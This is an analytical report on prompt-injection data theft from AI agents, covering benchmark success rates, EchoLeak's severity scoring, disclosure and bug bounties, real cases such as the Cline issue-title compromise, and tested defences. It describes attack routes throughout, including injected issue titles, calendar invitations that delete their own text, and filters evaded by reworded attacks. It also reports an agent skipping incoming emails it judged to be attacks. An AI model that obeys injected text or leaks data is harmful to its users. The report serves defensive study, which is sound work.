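GPT-Red is a strong attacker against models that haven't trained against it. On a copy of the Arena's scenarios, it found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human attackers did so in 13%. OpenAI also ran it against a Codex agent in ten data-exfiltration scenarios, and it succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when simply told to attack. A success rate depends on the attacker as well as the target, and a model can go from very weak to very strong against one attacker within a few releases.

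### Reasoning, safeguards and harness

Reasoning before acting can make a model safer in one setting and more vulnerable in another. The table gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 as a share of attempts. The safeguards in the last column are the injection probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

| Setting | With thinking | Without thinking | With thinking and safeguards |
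|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% | 5.11% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 17.8% | 0.08% |

Turning on thinking cut the attack success rate in coding by more than half but raised it in browser use from 17.8% to 31.5%. Each setting had its own attacks and scenarios, so the difference could come from either the kind of work or the attacks used. In the Arena's rerun, thinking made Kimi K2 slightly more resistant. Given these mixed results, a buyer can't assume that turning thinking on makes a model safer.

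A safeguard's effect also depends on the setting. The probes reduced the attack success rate by about 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. The attacker broke eight of the 14 computer-use scenarios with the probes on and seven with them off, so the probes made single attempts less likely to work but did not reduce the number of scenarios at risk.

To measure the effect of the harness, Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which 20 teams built defences around the same small model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Attackers won between 5.7% and 32.2% of contests, depending on the harness. This 26.5-point spread is about three times the gap between the best and worst of the three leading models in the main experiment. Excluding two harnesses that crashed often, the spread is still 23.7 points.

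A harness can also have a low attack success rate because it makes the model refuse everything. That does not seem to explain the best results here, because the two teams with the lowest rates passed about 97% of ordinary requests on the first try. However, they may have submitted different versions of their harnesses for the two tests.

### What 6,000 failures can prove

In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI agent and trick it into revealing a file of secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that nobody had obtained the secrets after 6,000 attempts.

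A result of zero only sets an upper limit on the true success rate. If n independent tries all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7 ÷ n, using the usual 95% confidence interval. For 6,000 tries, the limit is about 0.06%, or one success in 1,600.

However, the attempts were not independent. In the first three days, 1,600 senders sent the agent 4,000 emails (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails that looked like more attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An office agent would have no such warning. If only the first 500 emails were a fair test, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

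The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones people sent. Most were single emails, and the agent did not answer all of them, so the senders got little feedback for improving their attacks. The agent's instructions forbade it to reveal that file or any credentials, and other experiments have found that models are less likely to reveal passwords than other private data. The result therefore does not measure how often the agent would reveal a salary or a client's address if asked.

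Other tests of the same model suggest how much these conditions matter. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus 4.6 also lost none of its 315 contests in the first round. But when attackers had 15 rounds and feedback, they got the other user's password in half of the 60 repeat contests. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban also ran Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw. One of their 50 email attacks worked, though they tested a wider range of harmful goals.

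The challenge is good evidence that casual attackers rarely get a well-guarded secret out of this model with a single email. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. The result surprised Willison, who sees it as a sign that developers' training is working. He still advises against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

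### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons that a larger sample can't fix. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. The two numbers would measure different things no matter how many patients took part. They say that the quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing and that each test must measure its quantity accurately. Their main example is jailbreaking, but both conditions apply equally to data theft.

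A fair comparison of how well different vendors' models resist exfiltration would hold the following fixed:

- The data at stake and the attacker's goal, with exfiltration scored separately from other harms.
- The definition of a success and the judge that applies it, including whether a leak still counts if the model tells the user about it.
- The denominator and the attempt budget, with results for each scenario as well as the average.
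- The attacker's skill, computing budget and access to feedback. Testers should spend equal effort on attacking each model, and no model should have trained on that attacker's output.
- The reasoning setting, or at least a stated rule for choosing it, and the exact version of each model.
- The harness, tools, memory and safeguards, if the aim is to compare models. To compare products, testers should instead use each vendor's own software with its default settings.

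## How are product flaws disclosed, scored and disputed?

Disclosures of flaws in commercial products rarely include an attack success rate. The public usually gets a researcher's account of the attack, sometimes with an entry in a public database and a severity score out of ten, which doesn't measure how often the attack works. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, at 9.3, while the US government's database scored it at 7.5.

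### From private report to publication

Most researchers practise coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw to the vendor privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. Publishing earlier would give criminals a working attack, but customers who hear nothing in the meantime can't protect themselves.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems surfaced in May, and Aim Labs waited to publish until Microsoft had dealt with them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) dates the final fix to May. Aim Labs published on 11 June.

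Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation as of 14 June. But only Microsoft has the server logs that could reveal an earlier theft, so outsiders largely have to rely on its statement.

The wait before publication varies. Cato waited until Microsoft had closed all three ReLeak routes, while Adversa AI published its Grok attack when the flaw was still unfixed.

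### Reading EchoLeak's 9.3

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people can be sure they mean the same one. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. The programme authorises organisations, many of them vendors, to assign the numbers. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak's number itself, reserving it two months before publication.

The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST maintains. A scorer rates the flaw on eight components, and a formula turns the ratings into a number from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classes scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and those above 8.9 as critical. The NVD sometimes publishes its own score alongside the vendor's.

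| Component | What it asks | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Network (anywhere) | Network |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on things the attacker can't control? | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account? | None | None |
| User interaction | Must someone else do something first? | None | None |
| Scope | Does the damage extend beyond the flawed component's own security controls? | Changed (yes) | Unchanged (no) |
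| Confidentiality | How serious is the loss of secrecy? | High | High |
| Integrity | Can the attacker alter data? | Low | None |
| Availability | Can the attacker interrupt the service? | None | None |
| **Score** | | **9.3, critical** | **7.5, high** |

Both sets of ratings give 3.9 for how easy the flaw is to exploit. For its impact, Microsoft's ratings give 4.7 and NVD's give 3.6. Under NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the scorer adds the two parts, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope has changed, and rounds up to one decimal place:

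NVD: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

Scope makes the larger difference. Changing it alone would raise NVD's score to 8.6, and the integrity rating accounts for the rest of the gap. (Scope here is a CVSS term, unrelated to Aim Labs' "LLM scope violation".) One argument for Microsoft's rating is that the flaw was in Copilot but the data came from mailboxes, files and chats, which have their own access controls. An argument against it is that Copilot was using the employee's permissions and opened nothing that the employee couldn't. The public record contains no reason for either rating. In other cases, NVD analysts have rejected a changed scope because nobody had identified a security boundary that the attack crossed.

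Two of the ratings on which Microsoft and NVD agree are also debatable: low attack complexity and no user interaction. FIRST reserves low complexity for attacks where the attacker "can expect repeatable success", but Aim Labs didn't publish how often EchoLeak worked, and a language model can respond differently to the same text. SC Media reports that the victim in Aim's video asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email. That is ordinary use of the product, so the attack fits the usual meaning of zero-click, but the victim still has to act. Rating user interaction as required would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 (critical) to 8.2 (high).

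Microsoft hasn't given all Copilot leaks the same severity score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later leak with the same ratings as EchoLeak and the same score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another, in Copilot's business chat, that Microsoft scored at 7.5 with scope unchanged. Microsoft labelled both of these leaks "critical", and the short public descriptions don't explain why their scores differ.

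A CVSS base score describes a reasonable worst case. FIRST excludes the number of customers from the score, which stays the same after the vendor fixes the flaw. A separate "temporal" score reflects whether a fix or attack code is available. CVE-2025-59252 has a temporal score of 8.1.

### Why many cloud flaws have no CVE

Administrators use CVE numbers to identify software they need to update. When a vendor repairs its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and cloud companies long saw no need to notify them. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022), a 2019 rule allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw only if customers or other companies had to act.

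In *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024), Microsoft promised that critical flaws in its cloud services would now get CVE numbers even if customers didn't have to do anything. EchoLeak got its number a year later, but the promise doesn't cover less severe leaks.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid refusing a flaw a CVE number solely because it is in a cloud service or an AI system. They recommend, but don't require, a number for any flaw that could cause significant harm. The vendor usually gets the first chance to decide whether to assign one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must judge whether a vulnerability exists.

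Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. A researcher who only fools an injection classifier may therefore not get a vulnerability number. Getting data out as well makes the case much stronger.

The CVE system is better suited to software that customers run themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* mentions three CVEs in Anthropic's connector for Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Anyone running an old copy of the connector needs to know about them.

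### Narrow fixes that outsiders can't test

Vendors usually repair a leak by blocking the outbound channel, because they can't make a model reliably ignore injected instructions.

Johann Rehberger, who later found the file-upload flaw in Claude, followed one such repair for about three years. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he writes that he reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023 and found "little traction or appetite to fix the problem". He reported the same flaw to Microsoft, which blocked most images in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a check on web addresses in December 2023 but didn't explain how it decided which were safe. Rehberger worked out parts of the check by experiment and found ways around it. He also found that the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone lacked the check.

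OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and later described it in a paper. ChatGPT now opens an address freely if OpenAI's web crawler has already found it, but not if the model has just made it up. Rehberger calls this a significant improvement, though small amounts of data can still get out. He also notes that the check protects only the outbound channel and does nothing to stop injection.

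Outsiders struggle to verify a fix on a vendor's servers because they can't inspect the code or run the old and new versions side by side. If they repeat the attack and it fails, the vendor may have removed the weakness, or a classifier may have learned to recognise that wording. A successful repeat is much more conclusive, as when Brave found that Perplexity's fix for its Comet browser was incomplete.

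Public databases are little help. EchoLeak's record has no version number, yet Positive Technologies advises customers to make sure Copilot is "updated to the version released in May 2025 or later". Customers can't do this because Microsoft updates the service for them. In November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft's fix, GCVE still listed a 7% chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days.

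### When the vendor disagrees

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often "inherent to product features" and needs protections around it. Many disputes over prompt injection are about which category applies. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, so its vendor may regard injection as a risk to manage, while a researcher who has taken data that way considers it a vulnerability to fix.

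GitHub called Aonan Guan's attack on its Copilot Agent a known limitation of the design. In GitHub's defence, the attack worked only if a person assigned the poisoned issue to the agent, but that person couldn't see the hidden instructions.

The Next Web complained that Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, paid bounties for such findings and "then kept quiet about the flaws". Withholding this information does more harm with these agents than with a chat assistant, because software teams choose which credentials the agents receive. The CVE rules recommend disclosure when anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk.

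The dispute over Claude's file-upload flaw was about the user's responsibility. Anthropic had warned of the risk in its documentation and left it to users to monitor Claude. But Rehberger's demonstration worked with the default network setting, so a victim could lose data without having changed it. Either side could cite the current CVE rules, which recommend treating a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, but let the assigner decide otherwise if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known. If most users never read the warning, it would hardly make the setting widely known.

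### What the bug bounties pay for

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty explicitly covers reports of data theft by prompt injection (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the rules Google introduced in October 2025. Microsoft's early 2026 bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot was open only to participants in a hacking event. Anthropic has a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Since May 2026, that program has also handled the company's other vulnerability reports.

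| Company | Data theft by injection | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if the attack works at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
| Google | Accepted as a leak of sensitive data, for up to $15,000 | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems that concern only content |
| Microsoft | Accepted if it affects someone other than the attacker | Known flaws, types of flaw it is already working on, and attacks that need unlikely user actions |
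| Anthropic | Not mentioned in the exclusion for model responses | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |

Google's AI bug bounty rules exclude prompt injection itself but pay for its results. For example, an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker qualifies, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google managers admitted the scope of earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

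OpenAI's 50% threshold spares its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes serious attacks. If an emailed injection works one time in ten, an attacker who sends it to 20 employees has about an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

Microsoft's exclusion of flaw types it is already working on could cover many injection attacks if it defines a type broadly. Awards also depended on how a flaw was labeled, with a maximum of $8,000 for a critical information disclosure and $20,000 for a critical command injection. Microsoft's public record for EchoLeak uses both terms. A separate Microsoft bounty for Copilot requires researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so someone whose attack exploits both the model and the product may have to deal with both companies.

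Anthropic's exclusion leaves some doubt about whether it covers injection attacks, because they involve both a model's response and the code around it. Anthropic also has an invitation-based bounty for model safety. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* states that participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. This limits what the public can learn from the bounty.

### How far to trust a security firm's account

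Most published attacks on chat and office assistants come from companies that sell defences against them. These companies choose which products to attack and have little reason to publish their failures. Many of their reports show one successful run and give no success rate. One success in one try gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true rate. If the researcher made 50 attempts and published only the one that worked, the observed rate was 2%.

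Press coverage seldom corrects researchers' claims to be first. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) repeated Aim's claim, and Positive Technologies' database entry does much the same. Yet Rehberger says he reported a zero-click leak to OpenAI two years before Aim Labs found EchoLeak. Aim's claim might hold under a narrower definition of zero-click, but repetition by several outlets doesn't confirm it.

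A working attack on a live product proves that every step was possible with the vendor's protections running, which a simulation can't prove. In EchoLeak's case, Microsoft also marked the report as confirmed in its own CVE record, which is stronger support than news coverage.

### Why a count of flaws doesn't rank vendors

The number of CVEs listed for each vendor partly reflects how openly that vendor discloses flaws. Microsoft has promised to assign CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws, so its products will show more entries than those of a vendor that fixes its servers without disclosing the flaws.

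The counting rules also distort the totals. The CVE programme recommends separate numbers for flaws that a vendor can fix separately, but a single number when the assigner isn't sure. Products that share the same vulnerable code also share a number. If a fix is incomplete, the remaining weakness can get a new number or keep the old one. ReLeak had three routes, which Microsoft closed on three different dates, so it could reasonably count as one attack or three flaws.

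Bounties also distort the count of disclosed flaws by drawing researchers to the products that offer them, and non-disclosure agreements keep some findings private. Vendors don't publish how many people tried and failed to break each product, so the count can't be turned into a success rate.

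## Have criminals stolen data this way?

Someone used prompt injection to steal credentials from Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, and the theft led to a tampered release of its software in February 2026. The thief may have been a bug hunter rather than a criminal. No equally well-documented case shows a criminal taking a person's emails or a company's files through a chat or office assistant. However, criminals are interested in the technique, and victims could easily miss such a theft.

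### What "no evidence of exploitation" rests on

Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. But a vendor can only search the logs it has kept, and it has to know what to look for. It might miss a thief who sent data out through a different channel than the researchers did.

An ordinary break-in often leaves signs such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a malicious program. In an injection attack, the vendor's software opens the files with the employee's permissions, and the data may leave through a trusted service such as Teams or Bing. The victim may see a normal answer.

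The injection itself is only text. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, describes a PDF containing an injection. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with the PDF. Proofpoint also examined a malicious calendar invitation with instructions for an assistant to upload the victim's data and then delete the injected text.

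Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and see an injection where there was none, because agents sometimes leak data with no attacker involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant exposed live passwords after it failed to find a configuration file. Someone who found only the exposed passwords might have suspected an injection.

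### Injections found on web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers looked for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matches by intent, and reviewed the results by hand. Many of the matches were research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away.

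A small number of the injections Google found aimed to steal data, and Google's example was a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced exfiltration techniques that researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be only a few pages.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sounded more alarmed in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), which describes web-based injection as "actively weaponized". But the most common aim in its data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). One of its twelve examples was an attempt to obtain a company's contact details through text in the footer of a personal website.

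Unit 42 rated that attempt "critical". It based its ratings on what the attacker wanted, because defenders know little about which injections succeed, so the rating doesn't mean that any data leaked. The most elaborate case Unit 42 found was a scam advertisement containing 24 injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use.

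Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, also found injections on live websites. These searches show that people are trying the technique, but the searches covered web pages, not email.

### Tools for sale

Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums offering tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with prompt injections in them. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The calendar tool exploits software that adds invitations to a victim's calendar before the victim accepts them, so an assistant may read the injection when it summarises the day.

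The sale of a product doesn't prove that anyone has used it to steal data, or even that the attack works. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would act on the text in one of the PDFs, because of where the tool had put that text. Proofpoint also had not yet seen criminals use hidden injections regularly or on a large scale.

### Attempts against working agents

In one confirmed case, a cloud provider tried to collect data from users' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool through an agent when ordinary queries began to return errors. Some errors contained instructions for the agent to send back the user's login name and email address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's instructions and list of tools.

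Alibaba Cloud confirmed in December 2026 that it had sent the instructions. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them as prompts. It said a high rate of requests had triggered them, although the developer could trigger the response with a single request labeled as coming from the official tool. The developer's agent sent nothing back. The Hacker News found no evidence that any other agent had complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

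The malicious AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found in October 2026 looks more like a criminal attempt, but the company says it stopped the agent in time, so this isn't a confirmed theft either.

### How an issue title led to a tampered release

Cline's coding agent has been installed about five million times. In December 2025 the company added a separate agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to sort the issues filed in its public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing an issue, and the agent could run commands.

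*Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains the flaw. The harness copied each issue's title directly into the model's prompt. When Khan tested injected titles on a copy of the repository, Claude followed the injected instructions every time, even though the same model had been the most resistant in the 2025 Arena competition. Khan's injection looked like a routine preparation step for the agent's task, and it had Claude install a package whose code ran before the model could inspect it.

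The issue-sorting agent shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a new test version of Cline's software every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal that job's publishing credentials, which the agent itself didn't have.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but someone had already attacked it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traces the attack to an issue filed on 28 January, with an injection copied from Khan's publicly visible tests. The attacker closed the issue after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". The issue later disappeared from GitHub, and Bargury recovered it from a public archive of GitHub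 activity, a kind of record that doesn't exist for private mailboxes.

Cline then tried to replace its credentials. According to its *Post-mortem* (2026), it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and the management page it checked didn't list the token that was still active. On 11 February, Cline told Khan it had revoked all the old tokens. Six days later, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw.

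The tampered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) passes on an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer computers may have been affected than the headline suggests, since one computer can download a package more than once.

Besides prompt injection, the attacker needed the shared cache, a publishing job that relied on it, and Cline's failure to revoke the token. The evidence that the injection led to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool Khan had written. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. But the attacker's scripts on GitHub were gone, and Khan, writing before the tampered release, called the entry point unclear. The AI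 Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, likewise says that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection.

Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter. The attacker's account had just probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and OpenClaw is a legitimate program. That would explain why the attacker added something harmless, but the release was still unauthorised. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

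Cline states that nobody accessed or exfiltrated user data. It compared the tampered release with the previous one and found that the main program was identical and the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw. It also checked the other releases published since December. This is good evidence that the releases contained no code for stealing users' data. But Cline's own credentials were stolen, so the case comes close to a grade 4 theft, although the exact route and whether the thief was a criminal remain uncertain.

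A later GitHub campaign looks similar but did not use prompt injection. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious posts to 61 public repositories, most within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The posts contained hidden commands, as in the Comment and Control attack, but the commands worked only where a project's automation pasted the text directly into program code, which doesn't require a language model. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases and couldn't say whether any code had changed.

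### Attacking an agent and attacking with one

In some of the most publicised AI-related thefts, criminals used a model as their own tool. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, known as GTG-1002, the attackers directed their own Claude Code agent to break into other organisations, and the victims didn't need to use AI. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* pairs the campaign with EchoLeak in its headline, but in EchoLeak an outsider's text takes control of the victim's assistant.

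In late October and early November 2026, an attacker's agent searched Perplexity's servers for cloud credentials, at one point sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It looked for ordinary server flaws and didn't try to inject instructions into Perplexity's models. The attack failed, but The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that related attacks obtained cloud credentials from two other companies.

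*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes another reported attack with an agent, in which the agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data.

Security companies disagree about how widely criminals use AI. The title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group. His group found that attackers' agents had planned and carried out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Sophos' *AI in the underground* finds that only a limited number of criminals have added generative AI to their toolkits. Even if Hultquist is right, that wouldn't show that criminals are injecting instructions into other people's agents.

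### Few attacks, or few detected?

Researchers have demonstrated many more leaks than anyone has traced to criminals, perhaps because few criminals have tried. Google argues that attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable because a compromised AI system often failed to carry out the harmful action. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change methods while tricking people still works so well.

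The other explanation is that thefts happen and nobody notices, because they leave so few traces.

The evidence suggests that criminals made little use of prompt injection to steal data, at least up to mid-2026. Attempts are easier to find than successful thefts, because the injected text sits on a page or in an email whether or not a model follows it. Google and Proofpoint both looked for attempts and found little sign of large-scale use. But a search for familiar phrases can miss an injection written like ordinary business email, as EchoLeak's was. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to reduce their costs.

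Canaries could help to settle the question. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos put unique web addresses and fake credentials into about two million prompts to AI services as canaries. Strangers visited the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos attributed this to compromised providers, unauthorised access and poor data handling, not to prompt injection. But the same method could reveal otherwise unnoticed thefts from agents. The table compares the results expected from this test and three others under each explanation.

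| Test | If few criminals are trying | If many thefts go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Plant canaries in similar accounts with and without agents | Thieves use both sets about equally often | Thieves use more canaries from accounts with agents |
| Search stored emails for injections, including ones without familiar phrases | Few injections | Many injections, some followed by unexplained outbound requests |
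| Run decoy agents that strangers can contact | Mostly pranks and researchers' tests | Frequent attempts to steal data |
| Check agents' records when investigating data breaches | Almost all breaches have other causes | Some unexplained breaches trace back to an injection |

A canary can show that a secret leaked, but not how. To identify an injection as the cause, investigators would also need a record of what the agent read and which tools it then used. That record would have to be stored where neither the agent nor the attacker could delete it.

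## Which defences kept the data in when they were tested?

Two defences stopped every leak in Rahman and Kim's tests. One let the agent send data only to places on a closed list. The other used one model to plan the work and a separate model to read outside content. Both limit what the agent can do. Training models to ignore injections and screening what they read were less reliable, because a reworded attack could get through.

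The defences act at different steps of the attack. Screening tries to keep the malicious email from reaching the model, and training tries to keep the model from following the email's instructions. Splitting the agent prevents the part that reads the attacker's text from accessing the secret. A destination list stops the agent from sending data to unapproved addresses, while a confirmation prompt relies on the user to block the transfer.

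| Defence | Reworded attacks that leaked the secret | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of destinations | 0% | Blocks legitimate traffic to all other sites |
| Planner and reader split | 0% | 9 of 10 summaries of clean pages were still good |
| Broad confidentiality rule | 0%, but 48.8% with narrower wording | None reported |
| SecAlign, a published fine-tuning defence | 32.5% | None reported |
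| Separate input channel for web pages | 38.8% | None reported |

Rahman and Kim tested the confidentiality rule on gpt-4o, which leaked in 31.9% of trials under an ordinary rule. They tested the split, SecAlign and the separate channel on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, which leaked in 21.2% of trials with no defence. They don't conclude that SecAlign made leaks more likely, since each figure comes from a single run.

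The first two zeros follow from the designs, because the list blocks every destination not on it, whatever the message contains, and the reader never has access to the secret. The agent took only one action per task, which probably made the split look more effective than it would be on longer tasks. Those often require a new plan after the agent reads something.

### Training the model

SecAlign trains a model to prefer its user's instructions to injected ones. To check that they had set it up correctly, Rahman and Kim tried a standard injection 20 times. The unprotected model obeyed every time and the SecAlign-trained model never did. The training worked against the kind of attack it was built for, but not against leaks disguised as routine steps. The test was demanding, because SecAlign's makers had trained the model to answer text requests rather than to run a tool-using agent.

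The confidentiality rule listed ways of leaking the secret and forbade disclosing it "in any form". gpt-4o leaked the secret in none of 120 trials with that phrase in the rule, and in 39 of 80 without it. Because the rule depends so heavily on those three words, it offers little assurance against untested attacks.

Developers also train models on attacks that have already worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that training on more of these attacks can produce a weaker agent.

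Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against small open models in 560 practice tasks, and then trained the models on the successful attacks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then tested each trained agent against three attacks it had not been trained on. At worst, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 47.5% of tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 27.5%.

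The agent trained on the larger collection did worse in three of four set-ups, which covered two models and two training methods, but the numbers are small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the widest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 that the researchers had picked because simple attacks already worked on them. In the other three set-ups, the gap was one or two tasks. The experiment also compared agents trained on two collections from different tools, so it doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection does harm, or that a trained agent is weaker than an untrained one.

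He and colleagues suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of near-duplicates. An attack tool rewarded for each success gains little from finding a second trick once one works. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's makers found that their tool could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

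To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each collection's strategies accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's also stopped improving early. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for new strategies and reached about 0.60. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries per task succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks against agents trained with PIPETTE. PIPETTE also changes the training method, so greater variety may not fully explain the result.

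Training on the PISmith and RL-Hammer attacks also made the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, worse at ordinary tasks. It completed 40.2% of them before training and between 15.5% and 29.9% afterwards. One likely reason is that an agent can learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's work undone. PIPETTE avoided this loss on Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.9% of tasks before training and 65.0% afterwards.

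### Screening what goes in and out

A filter can look for injections before the agent reads a page. Rahman and Kim used a second model, gpt-4o-mini, to check only whether a page asked for a secret. It flagged all 80 reworded attacks and no clean pages. They call this result an upper limit because they had told the filter exactly what to look for.

General-purpose filters did worse against attackers who could revise their text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, first with a fixed attack and then with an automated attacker that learned only whether each version had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the automated attacker raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. These figures count all hijacked actions, not just leaks.

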